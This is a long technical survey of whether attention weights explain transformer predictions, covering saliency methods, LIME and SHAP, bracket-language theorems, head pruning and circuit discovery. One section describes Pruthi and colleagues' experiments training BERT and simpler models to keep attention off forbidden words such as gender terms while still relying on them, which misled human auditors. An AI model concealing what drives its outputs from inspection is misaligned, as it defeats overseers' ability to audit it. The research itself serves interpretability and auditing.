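|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
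| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The study attributes the violations of raw attention mainly to its lack of a sign, but the second row suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient leaves every weight positive, yet it reduces violations at least as much as adding the sign does. Attention alone often seems to select the wrong word, whether that word supports or opposes the prediction.

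Raw attention had one of the highest rates, roughly 40% in LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about images. A token with no real effect will raise the model's confidence about as often as it lowers it, and the test counts even a tiny change in the wrong direction, so irrelevant tokens alone would produce a rate near one half. The high rates may therefore mean that the most attended token was often irrelevant, not that it opposed the prediction. The study tested transformers only on questions about images, so the rate could be different for BERT on text. Norm-weighting also can't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction, because a length, like an attention weight, can't be negative, and it was among the worst methods in the test.

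### Training a model to hide its attention

The adversarial models of the 2019 dispute moved attention anywhere, as long as it differed from the original. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, had a more specific aim. They chose words that a model should not appear to use, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty for attending to them:

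**R = −λ log(1 − m)**

where m is the total attention on the forbidden words. If m is 0.99, the penalty is 4.6λ. If m is 0.01, it is only 0.01λ.

One of Pruthi and colleagues' tasks was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. More than 80% of the surgeons were men, and the team removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons to make gender a stronger predictor of the label. In another task, they attached a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and forbade attention to the review, which contains all the evidence about sentiment. The table gives the results for BERT, with attention from [CLS] averaged over the heads and λ = 1.

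| Task | Forbidden words | Accuracy without them | Accuracy, normal training | Attention to them | Accuracy with penalty | Attention to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | under 0.001% |
| Gender of a person | Gender words | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Sentiment | The film review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.6% | under 0.001% |
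| Admission from reference letters | Rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 75.2% | under 0.01% |

The clearest evidence comes from the sentiment task, where BERT can do no better than chance without the review. Its accuracy of 90.6% therefore means that it still uses the review, although its attention map shows almost no weight there. The surgeon task alone would be weaker evidence, because gender words add only about two points. Simpler models sometimes lost much more accuracy when their attention was hidden. On the sentiment task, a BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%.

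Pruthi and colleagues traced the workarounds in two simpler models, and both exploit gaps already described. In a BiLSTM, the information moved to neighboring words before the attention layer. Even after the researchers set the attention to all gender words to zero, the model identified the person's gender more than 99% of the time. The other model had no recurrent encoder to move information between words, so it learned much longer vectors for the gender words, which made up for their tiny weights. Norm-weighted attention could expose these longer vectors, but not the movement of information in the BiLSTM.

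They also showed heat maps from the surgeon task to three graduate students. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when attention was normal and 0% when it was manipulated, although the manipulated model depended on gender just as much. The students still rated the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 on average for how well they captured what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the normal ones. The sample is very small, but the study is a concrete example of the plausible yet unfaithful explanation that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

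These models were specially trained to keep their attention weights from showing what they used, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary BERT's weights are misleading in the same way. It does answer one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections, because the misleading weights come from trained models and not from a separate search for each text. An auditor who sees only the attention maps can't tell which kind of training produced them.

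### A defense from machine translation

Attention has a better record as an explanation in translation, where the decoder has to locate the relevant part of the source sentence for each word it produces. When Pruthi and colleagues trained a recurrent English-to-German model to put less attention on the corresponding source words, attention to them fell from 20.6% to 1.1%, but translation quality also fell, from a BLEU score of 24.4 to 20.6.

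Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, argued that the decoder's attention to the source sentence largely explains a translation model's predictions, even where the attention weights seem wrong. They trained a German-to-English transformer and compared these weights with word alignments marked by people. The source word with the most attention was often not the one people had matched to the English word. In many of these errors, the most attention went to the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence token.

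They argue that the model uses these end tokens to ignore the source. One of the tokens has a value vector close to zero, so a decoder head that attends to it adds almost nothing, and the residual connection passes on what the decoder already had. Four of five models trained with different seeds used the end-of-sentence token this way, and the fifth used the final punctuation mark.

In the main example, the decoder can predict "gentlemen" from "ladies and" with little information from the German sentence, and it attends mostly to an end token when it writes the word. Across the test set, the decoder puts more than half of its attention on end tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 4.5% of auxiliary verbs.

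If the end tokens only hide the word with the second-highest attention weight, ignoring them should reveal better word matches. The table gives alignment error rates, where lower is better. Attention in the decoder can be matched to either the word about to be generated or the one just generated. GIZA++ is a standard word alignment program.

| Method, best layer | Word about to be written | Word just written |
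|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norm-weighted attention (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Weights, ignoring end tokens | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Weights, also favoring influential heads | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Ferrando and Costa-jussà provide good evidence that attention in translation carries information about word matches and about how much the model uses the source. Their claim that attention weights "largely explain" the model's predictions is stronger. They estimated reliance on the source by adding small amounts of noise to the source words and measuring how much the output probability varied. They compared these values with attention mainly in a single sentence, and they did not change the attention weights to test whether the prediction also changed.

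The interpretation of attention weights also depends on the value vectors. Someone who saw only the attention map would conclude that the full stop matters most for "gentlemen". The same interpretation may be useful for BERT, where a large weight on [SEP] probably means the head is doing little, but one has to check the length of the value vector first.

### Attention or saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought that much of this debate was unnecessary. In their view, most papers that use attention as an explanation do so to show a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose and take into account the whole calculation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle of it.

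An attention weight leaves out the size of what it multiplies, and a gradient used alone has the same weakness. Suppose a model computes 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 2. The gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, so the output is more sensitive to a. But a contributes only 0.3 to the result, while b contributes 2. A simple saliency method accounts for this by multiplying the gradient for each input by the input itself. Bastings and Filippova call the gradient alone sensitivity and the product saliency.

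They also reject convenience as a reason to use attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They point out that researchers often test attention by comparing it with gradients. If gradients are good enough to serve as the standard, researchers could use them as the explanation.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate, gives two replies to doubts about attention as an explanation. First, a model learns its attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if they could also serve as an explanation without an extra tool. This is a reason to want attention to work, but not evidence that it does. Second, the debate had led to methods that make attention more faithful. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reports that attention weights remain a common debugging tool despite the doubts about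 them.

The review by Bibal and colleagues finds that changing attention weights often has little effect when a model processes a single text, but lowers performance when the model must relate two texts, as in translation or entailment. This agrees with Neely and colleagues' results for DistilBERT on MNLI. Bibal and colleagues see promise in effective attention and in supervised attention, which trains a model to attend to the words that people highlight. Supervised attention can improve accuracy and makes heat maps more plausible, but it does not by itself make them faithful, for the same reason that Pruthi and colleagues' penalty did not stop their models from using gender.

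Saliency methods also have problems, some of which Bastings and Filippova acknowledged. Removing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may drop simply because the input is strange. A list of scores for single words can't show that "not" and "good" matter together.

More recent work has made the case for saliency methods less clear. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every such method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent, and that researchers should report them. I would still prefer saliency methods to attention for explaining a single prediction, because they at least try to measure a word's effect on the output,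 but a heat map from one method is not enough to establish which words the model used.

Bastings and Filippova do not criticize research on what attention heads do, which they call a perfectly justified goal. Saliency scores for words could not replace that research because they don't identify which heads contributed to the prediction. Finding out whether the heads that survive pruning have linguistic functions therefore still requires studying those heads.

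## Mathematical results on attention patterns, 2023 to 2025

Nobody knows exactly how a model should judge entailment or paraphrase, so it is hard to say what BERT's attention maps should look like. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* avoids this problem by using an artificial language with simple, fully specified rules. It proves that a small transformer can master this language with attention maps that show none of the language's structure, and reports that ordinary training usually produces maps unlike the one people would expect. Two papers from 2024 apply similar mathematics to gradients and other alternatives to attention, and one finds a problem with those alternatives too.

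### A language of brackets

A Dyck language consists of correctly nested brackets. With round and curly brackets, "({})" is valid and "({)}" is not. The model reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. At most one closing bracket is valid at each step, because it must match the last bracket still open. Researchers like this language because its nested structure and long-distance links resemble those of sentences with clauses inside clauses.

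A person would solve the task with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its end. They would add each opening bracket to the stack and remove it when they reached the matching closing bracket. For "({()", the stack grows to three brackets, then the final ")" reduces it to "({". The last item is now "{", so the only valid closing bracket is "}".

If a transformer worked this way, each position should attend mainly to the last bracket still open. In "({()", the final ")" would attend to "{". Other researchers had found such stack-like attention maps in trained transformers in 2020, and a mathematical analysis in 2021 supported the idea.

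### The balance condition

The main theorem covers two-layer transformers in which each bracket can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. It assumes a "minimal" first layer, whose output for a bracket depends only on the bracket's type and its depth (the number of brackets open at that point). The second layer therefore receives the information it needs to find the correct bracket, without irrelevant information such as the bracket's position.

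Let y be a closing bracket that leaves at least one other bracket open. In the second layer, y gives every bracket x a score s(y, x), and x has a value vector v(x), here with its mean subtracted. The contribution of x is

**u(y, x) = exp(s(y, x)) · v(x)**

The softmax would also divide by the sum of the exponentials. That makes no difference here, because the next step, LayerNorm, rescales the summed vector to a fixed length anyway. The balance condition requires that for every matching pair, with opening bracket o and closing bracket c,

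**u(y, o) + u(y, c) = 0**

The reason is that inserting a matched pair such as "()" earlier in the string never changes which closing bracket is valid. Suppose the pair's contributions added up to a nonzero vector p. If all other contributions sum to r, inserting n pairs changes the total to r + np.

For example, let r be (1, 0) if the last open bracket is round and (−1, 0) if it is curly, and let p be (0, 0.1). After 10 insertions, the rescaled totals are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which the MLP can easily separate. After 1,000 insertions, they are (0.01, 1.00) and (−0.01, 1.00). With enough insertions, the difference becomes too small for the model to predict which bracket to close. A model that predicts perfectly at every length must therefore have p = 0.

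For the contributions to cancel, the two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and their lengths must offset the difference in attention. Since the value vectors don't depend on y, the difference between the two scores can't depend on y either. For any two closing brackets y and z of this kind,

**s(y, o) − s(y, c) = s(z, o) − s(z, c)**

This condition does not require the last open bracket to get the most attention. The paper also proves the converse, that if the attention scores satisfy the condition and the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, some choice of value vectors and MLP makes the model's predictions perfect for strings of any length.

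Real models train on short strings and never become perfect, so a second theorem covers the approximate case. For a nearly optimal model on strings of length N, the net contribution of a matched pair can be at most C/N times that of a short reference string, where C is a constant, so doubling the length halves the maximum imbalance.

### Solving the task with uniform attention

The simplest way to satisfy the condition on the scores is to give every token the same score. A model can then solve the task with uniform attention, as the string "({()" shows.

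The first layer must compute the depth. The model adds a start marker to the string, so there are five tokens, each with an attention weight of 0.2. The head counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing one as −1, which gives an average of (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. A separate average for the marker gives 1/5 = 0.2. Dividing 0.4 by 0.2 gives the depth, 2. Without the marker, the model couldn't distinguish "(" from "((", because both have an average of 1.

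In the second layer, each type of bracket at each level of nesting has its own direction. An opening bracket adds to that direction and its partner subtracts from it:

| Token | Attention weight | Round, level 1 | Curly, level 2 | Round, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ( | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| { | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| ( | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
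| Sum | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The matched pair cancels, and LayerNorm rescales the rest to 0.71 and 0.71. The residual connection carries the current depth, 2, to the MLP. The MLP retrieves the curly bracket at level 2 and predicts "}" as the only valid closing bracket. One would have expected attention to do this retrieval, but the proof uses a six-layer MLP.

The attention map makes five tokens look equally important, although the type of the closing bracket depends only on "{". Norm-weighted attention doesn't help much, because it correctly gives the start marker 0 but gives each of the four brackets 0.2, even though two of them cancel each other out.

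A model can also learn this solution in practice. When the researchers fixed all attention scores at zero and trained the rest of the model, it reached more than 99% accuracy.

The claim about strings of any length depends on an unusual design, in which the model normalizes the attention output before adding it to the incoming vector. In the more common design, which BERT uses, the model adds first and normalizes afterwards. As the string grows, the contribution of each open bracket, 0.2 in the example, shrinks towards zero and becomes negligible next to the incoming vector. A similar balance condition is still necessary, but it no longer guarantees perfect predictions at every length.

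### Attention maps after ordinary training

A proof that uninterpretable solutions exist doesn't show that training produces them, so the researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. They tested the models on positions where the next bracket was a closing one, so random guesses about its type would be right half the time. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention maps did not look like a stack.

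The maps also varied between models that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers measured this by adding up the squared differences between two maps. For example, two rows that put all their weight on different tokens differ by 1² + 1² = 2. The table shows averages over 40 random starts for the second layer's map of one test string.

| Model | Average difference between maps |
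|---|---|
| Standard first layer, with position information | 2.20 |
| Standard first layer, without position information | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated maps | 2.85 |

The paper says that training can reach vastly different solutions even in a severely constrained model. But the models with the minimal first layer had similar attention maps whatever their starting weights. Their maps changed mainly with the learning rate and with how the first layer encoded type and depth.

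Focused heads can differ more than random maps do, because random rows spread their attention widely. In a set of three-layer models tested on other strings, the difference was 0.07 in the first layer, 5.07 in the second and 24.06 in the third, compared with 3.33 for random maps. The first layer varied so little because its attention was always close to uniform.

Two models may solve the task in different ways, and each map could describe its own model correctly, so variation between models is not in itself evidence that any particular map is wrong. The models with uniform attention are better evidence, because they solve the task but their maps don't show how.

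Other trained models had the opposite problem, with attention maps that looked meaningful but had nothing to do with the task. The researchers trained transformers to copy their input, which requires no information from other positions because the residual connection already carries each bracket forward. A one-layer model copied with more than 90% accuracy, while its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. Someone who saw only the map would probably conclude that closing brackets played a special role in the task.

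The balance condition predicts performance better than the appearance of the maps does. The researchers tested models with a minimal first layer on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. The models were much less accurate than on short strings, but those closer to perfect balance tended to do better. The researchers then put nested pairs of brackets in front of a string during training and penalized the model if its predictions for the rest changed. This improved both balance and accuracy on long strings.

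The penalty trains the model to ignore matched pairs, so the improvement doesn't prove that better-balanced attention was the cause. In another experiment, where strings could end with brackets still open, the penalty again helped, but balance no longer predicted which models would do well on long strings. An attention map alone can't show balance, because balance depends on the value vectors as well as the scores.

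### Judging a network by one weight matrix

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* also proves a version of the lottery ticket hypothesis for whole transformers. For any transformer with L layers and weights of limited size, a somewhat wider transformer with 4L layers and random weights will, with high probability, closely approximate it after the right individual weights are deleted, without any training.

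The proof uses two random layers to imitate each original layer, which takes up half of the network. It prunes the other half so that those layers pass on their input unchanged. These pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network. For any single weight matrix, one can therefore prune the random network in two ways that leave that matrix identical, even though one pruned network predicts brackets, for example, and the other copies its input.

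The theorem is narrower than its title, "Indistinguishability From a Single Component", may suggest. The matrix is uninformative because it can be in a layer that contributes nothing to the model's computation, and anyone who also examined the other layers could find the difference. The theorem also covers only the removal of individual weights, not whole heads.

The paper is still relevant to pruned BERT models because it shows that what a surviving part does for the network can depend on which other parts survive. Nam and colleagues found something similar for the attention heads of Llama 3. The paper criticizes "myopic" methods, which look at one component at a time, but does not object to studying how several components work together in a particular model.

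### Gradients and LIME in closed form

If attention maps are unreliable, one can use other methods to explain a prediction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared several of them with attention in a model simple enough for explicit formulas. It has one attention layer, no MLP and no residual connection, and it classifies a film review using only the attention from [CLS]. With one head, its output is

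**f = Σ αₜ (w · vₜ)**

where αₜ is the attention weight of word t, vₜ is its value vector and w holds the weights of the output layer. The product w · vₜ is the word's own score, positive for praise and negative for criticism. The gradient of the output with respect to the word's input vector is

**∇ₜf = αₜ [Vᵀw + (w · vₜ − f) Kᵀq / √d]**

Here V and K are the matrices that produce values and keys, w is a column vector, q is the query of [CLS], and d is the dimension of a key. The first term in the brackets describes how changing the word would alter its contribution. The second term describes how changing the word would alter the attention it receives, and it matters only if the word's score differs from the whole review's score.

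The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, so attention and gradients tend to agree in a model like this. That may help explain why Jain and Wallace found much better agreement when each hidden state represented a single word. But when attention is held fixed, only the first term remains, and the gradient's length is exactly proportional to the attention weight, whatever the words mean. The two measures then agree automatically, so their agreement doesn't show that either identifies the important words.

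LIME, a widely used explanation method, works differently. It makes many copies of the text in which random words are replaced by an "unknown" token, runs the model on all of them and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The formula gives each word a coefficient, which serves as the explanation. Lopardo and colleagues proved that for long texts without repeated words, the coefficient is approximately

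**βₜ ≈ 3/2 (αₜ w · vₜ − αₕ w · vₕ)**

where h refers to the unknown token in the same position. If the unknown token contributes nothing, the coefficient is simply 1.5 times what the word adds to the output. Three words from an imaginary long review show the difference from attention:

| Word | Attention weight | Word's own score | Contribution to the output | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
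| the | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| charming | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| dull | 0.02 | −3 | −0.06 | −0.09 |

Attention ranks the words in exactly the wrong order. Like norm-weighted attention, it has no sign and does not show whether the output layer uses a value vector.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude, as Bastings and Filippova had argued, that gradients and LIME offer more useful insights than attention weights alone. The advantage makes sense in this model because its output is a sum of one term per word, and LIME approximately recovers those terms. BERT's output is not such a sum. The researchers' only evidence for a deeper model is one negative review classified by a six-layer transformer. They found a correlation of −0.42 between LIME's coefficients and the attention in the first layer, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the coefficients. For that review, attention roughly indicated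 how much each word mattered, but not whether it made the prediction more positive or more negative.

### Transformers and additive explanations

LIME describes a model with a formula in which every word adds a fixed amount. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that transformers can't represent formulas of this kind, apart from trivial cases. An additive model has the form

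**F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + Σ w(tᵢ)**

where b is a constant and w(tᵢ) is the weight of token i. The theorem also covers weights that depend on a token's position.

The proof uses texts that repeat one word. Suppose b is 0 and "perfect" has a weight of 1.5. An additive model outputs 1.5 for "perfect", 3 for "perfect perfect" and 4.5 for three repetitions. In a transformer without position information, all copies of the word have the same key and value vector v. With k copies, each gets an attention weight of 1/k, so the head's output is k × (1/k) × v = v. After the first layer, all positions again hold identical vectors, so the same argument applies to every later layer, and the transformer's output is the same for any number of repetitions.

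BERT differs from the transformer in the proof in two ways. First, it has position information, which could in principle help it count, though Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size could not use this information to undo the softmax for all possible texts. Second, BERT adds [CLS] and [SEP] to every input, while the texts in the proof contain only the repeated word. In the bracket example, a single start marker was enough for uniform attention to count. Similarly, the weight on [CLS] would fall as "perfect" was repeated, and later layers could use that, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to BERT as people use it.

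The experiments suggest that BERT nevertheless has the problem in practice. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, so that an additive formula was exactly right. They then trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts, keeping the models' usual position information. Under the formula, repeating "perfect" should increase the output, but the models' outputs barely changed. Simple networks without attention learned the increase fairly well.

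This also distorts explanations. SHAP, a method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, gave the word "perfect" too high a score in short texts and too low a score in long ones. The scores reflected the trained model rather than the rule that generated the data.

However, the theorem is about matching an additive formula on all texts, and an explanation of one prediction only has to work for small changes to one text. To test this, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens from reviews and used each method's scores to predict how the output would change. Their own method, SLALOM, had up to 70% less error than the best alternative. It gives every token two numbers, a value v and an importance s, and combines them as

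**F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ)**, where **αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ))**

In one film review, "the" has a positive value but very low importance. By itself it would make the output positive, but almost any other word outweighs it. The formula has the same form as Lopardo and colleagues' one-head model, except that each token's importance is fixed and doesn't depend on a query.

A single score per word can still be good enough to rank the words. Leemann and colleagues also ran a standard test that uses only this ranking, in which lower results are better. For BERT on film reviews, SLALOM's combined scores reached 0.023, LIME 0.024 and SHAP 0.026, while plain gradients were far worse at 0.611. The theorem is therefore mainly a reason not to treat the scores as exact amounts that can be added up. For finding which words mattered most, the choice among these alternatives to attention made a much bigger difference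 in this test than whether they assumed an additive model.

### From toy models to BERT

Toy tasks other than brackets also have uninterpretable solutions. Lopardo and colleagues describe a study of how transformers learn the topics of texts, in which a model with uniform attention came close to the best possible loss because its other parts compensated. In another study, transformers could solve a counting task either with attention that hardly depended on the tokens or with attention that depended on their meaning.

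The bracket theorems also show what is possible in larger models. A deeper transformer can contain the small one's solution, because its extra layers can pass on their input unchanged. A BERT that handles nested clauses correctly therefore need not have any head whose attention map shows the nesting.

But the theorems don't predict how often training on real language leads to such solutions. BERT's best head for objects finds the verb 87% of the time, so pre-training produces some readable patterns. The bracket models started from different random weights, so the variation between them is also a poor guide to the variation between fine-tuned copies of BERT.

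The results weaken the inference that the extra block maps among the super-survivors in pruned BERT models belong to heads with no role in grammar. In the bracket example, a head with uniform attention passes on everything the MLP needs to track the nesting, because the information is in the value vectors. BERT's block heads may not do anything similar, but their maps' shape isn't enough to rule it out.

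## Later tests of whether pruning finds interpretable heads

Voita and colleagues and Prasanna and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about the heads that survive pruning. Most of the last heads in the translation models had recognizable roles, while BERT's most consistent survivors were no more likely than other heads to have potentially linguistic attention maps. But the two studies differ in almost every respect:

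| | Voita and colleagues | Prasanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Translation model | Pre-trained BERT, fine-tuned |
| Task | Translating sentences | Nine GLUE tasks |
| Choice of heads | Gates trained together with the weights | Importance score, with the weights fixed |
| Heads examined | All heads left in a pruned encoder | Heads that survived all five runs |
| What counts as readable | Following position, grammar or rare words | A heterogeneous map |

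Any of these differences, including the difference in tasks, could explain the conflict. An English-to-Russian translation model has to work out which noun is the object, because Russian nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, while a model can often use shared words to judge whether two questions are duplicates.

### Fixed heads and adapting heads

An appendix to *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* suggests that the studies conflict because they define importance differently. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two readable heads do the same job, testing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. If training instead penalizes every open head and lets the others adjust, the model can close one and rely on the other, so a readable head survives.

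The appendix lists Michel et al. and Kovaleva et al. among the studies that held the other heads fixed, and describes the results of such studies as mostly pessimistic. For example, Kovaleva et al. found that on most of their tasks, the most important head in each layer was not interpretable. Voita et al. let the heads adapt together and got a more optimistic result. Prasanna et al.'s experiment fits the first group because they retrained BERT only after choosing the heads.

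According to the appendix, joint adaptation is more realistic because ordinary training never requires a model to work with one head missing. But heads that have adapted too much are no longer the original model's heads, and Voita and colleagues' positional heads began to follow grammatical relations during pruning. Joint pruning may therefore create interpretable heads as well as find them.

This explanation is a conjecture, based on studies that also differ in model and task. A direct test would be to train gates on a fine-tuned BERT and compare the attention maps of the heads that remain with those of heads chosen by importance score.

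In one of the paper's copying experiments, some heads of a four-layer model attended to the current position, which is all that copying requires, and others attended to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. Both attention patterns are easy to read, but only intervening on the heads would show which ones the model uses.

### Head roles and prunability in BERT

Budhraja and colleagues tested whether earlier findings about important heads help decide which to prune. Voita and colleagues had found the most important heads in the lower layers of the encoder and decoder, and in the upper layers of the attention that connects them. Budhraja and colleagues pruned an English-to-Russian model in two ways, keeping more heads either in these layers or in the others, then fine-tuned it. The full model had a BLEU score of 29.09.

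| Heads removed | More heads kept in "important" layers | More heads kept in the other layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Neither choice is consistently better, and the random draw of heads alone typically changes the score by about 0.2. Budhraja and colleagues concluded that interpreting attention heads does not strongly inform pruning. That conclusion is broader than their experiment supports, because they chose heads by location rather than by what each one attends to. The result does show that the choice of layers doesn't matter even when the remaining heads are allowed to adapt.

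Pande and colleagues examined heads' roles directly, using a statistical test because a few sentences with extreme attention can push a head's average over a threshold. The results were clear, with only 1.8% of p-values between 0.05 and 0.95. With 1,000 inputs per head, however, even small differences from the threshold become significant, so the results depend heavily on the threshold, which was set at three times the average attention, just above the mean score of 2.8.

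About 91% of BERT's heads had at least one role by this test. In the QNLI model, one head qualified for eight of nine detailed roles, such as attending to [SEP], to the next word or to a verb's subject. Roles this common can't explain why some heads survive pruning and others don't.

Layers with more heads that serve several roles may matter more to BERT's performance. Such heads were most common in the middle layers for QNLI and SST-2, but in the early layers for QQP. In Budhraja and colleagues' experiments, deleting all heads in the middle layers lowered scores on QNLI and SST-2 by about two points more, on average, than deleting all heads in the same number of top and bottom layers. On QQP the difference was only 0.1 points. These results fit the idea, but QQP is a weak test of it because pruning hardly changes its scores. Deleting half of BERT's heads at random lowered accuracy by 0.3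 points on QQP and 1.6 on QNLI.

### Heads shared between similar tasks

If heads have specific functions, similar tasks should need some of the same heads. *Self-Attention Attribution* reports that they do, whereas Prasanna and colleagues found no such tendency. The two studies measured importance differently. *Self-Attention Attribution* scores every link between two tokens by

**Attrₕ(A) = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂Aₕ dα**

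where A holds the attention weights of all heads in a layer, Aₕ those of head h, F is the model's output for the correct answer, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The calculation scales the attention up from zero to its actual values and averages the gradient along the way. A link with a weight of 0.5 and an average gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. A link to [SEP] with a weight of 0.9 and an average gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.009. A head's importance is the score of its strongest link, averaged over 200 examples.

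This ranking seems good. With only 10% of its heads left, BERT reached about 60% accuracy on MNLI, compared with about 40% for a ranking based on Michel and colleagues' gradient method.

Strongly correlated scores can still give dissimilar pruning masks. Suppose 4 of BERT's 144 heads score 1 on two tasks, and the other 140 have scores between 0 and 0.1 that are unrelated across the tasks. The correlation between the tasks is then about 0.97. But if pruning keeps the top 72 heads for each task, the two masks share about 37 heads, when chance would give 36. The correlation comes from the four high-scoring heads, which are too few to change the overlap much.

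Input format might also explain the agreement. The three tasks with similar important heads (MNLI, RTE and MRPC) all compare two sentences, while the exception, SST-2, classifies single sentences.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide a better test in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*. They trained one BERT on five tasks at once and ranked its heads for each task by Michel and colleagues' importance score. They then deleted the top 30% of heads for one task and measured accuracy on all five. AG News (sorting news articles by topic) and SST-2 each take a single text as input.

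| Heads deleted | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 87.6 | 90.3 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| Random 30% | 80.7 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 93.7 | 91.2 |
| Top 30% for MNLI | 58.2 | 71.5 | 61.4 | 92.0 | 85.3 |
| Top 30% for QQP | 62.5 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 91.5 | 85.1 |
| Top 30% for QNLI | 59.3 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 91.9 | 86.4 |
| Top 30% for AG News | 65.9 | 76.3 | 69.4 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
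| Top 30% for SST-2 | 69.5 | 77.4 | 74.0 | 86.5 | 82.5 |

For every task, removing its own top heads lowers performance the most, and far more than removing random heads, so the importance score finds heads that the trained model depends on. The three tasks that take two sentences as input also depend heavily on each other's top heads, which again suggests that input format matters.

To test whether format is the main reason tasks share heads, Li and colleagues turned AG News into a two-text task, in which the model judges whether two articles have the same topic. They measured how much more accuracy a task loses, relative to its full accuracy, when its own heads are pruned instead of the other task's. If format were the main reason, this difference between AG News and QNLI should have shrunk, but it rose from 10.1 to 10.6 percentage points. Format therefore explains little of the sharing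 here. However, the new task's accuracy fell to 56% and 65% after pruning, so if guessing gives about 50%, there was little room for a larger difference.

Fine-tuning produces much of this specialization. When Li and colleagues froze BERT and trained only the output layers, the average difference over ten pairs of tasks was 6.3 points smaller. But a head can be specialized for a task without having a readable attention map.

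### Pruning a model down to one behavior

Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used pruning to find circuits, small sets of components responsible for one behavior. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) applies pruning to indirect object identification. In this task, the next word after "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to" should be "Anna". The model has to detect that "Ben" appears twice and output the other name. Unlike in most GLUE tasks, researchers can say in advance which words a useful head should attend to.

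The method runs the model on the original text and on a corrupted version with a different correct answer, for example one in which Anna gives the mango away. Each component has a mask m between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

**h = m · h_clean + (1 − m) · h_corrupted**

A head passes on what it computed from the original text when its mask is open (m = 1), and what it computed from the corrupted text when m = 0. The corrupted version may push the model towards "Ben". Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts all the masks together, with a penalty for each open mask, so that the model still answers "Anna" with as few components as possible using the original text.

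Using corrupted inputs is a stricter causal check than deleting heads. Haider and colleagues argue that if a method only sets outputs to zero, pruning may put together a new solution from the remaining parts, as the strong lottery ticket theorems allow. With corrupted inputs, the pruned components supply evidence for the wrong answer.

However, this check can miss heads that do the same thing for both texts. If a head only recognizes that a name should come next, the method can prune it without affecting the result. The resulting circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not everything the model needs to complete the sentence.

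In GPT-2, 34 of 144 heads remained, and the circuit chose the right name 95.8% of the time. In the newer and larger Llama 3.2 1B, 58 of 512 heads remained, nearly all in layers 8 to 11 and 14 to 15. Haider and colleagues then looked at where these heads attend when the model is about to write the name, and how much each head's output directly raises the score of "Anna" relative to "Ben". Most of the surviving heads in the last two layers attend to the correct name, and several of them clearly raise its score. Others attend to the repeated name and lower its score. Researchers had found similar roles in GPT-2 in 2022 by tracing the circuit by hand.

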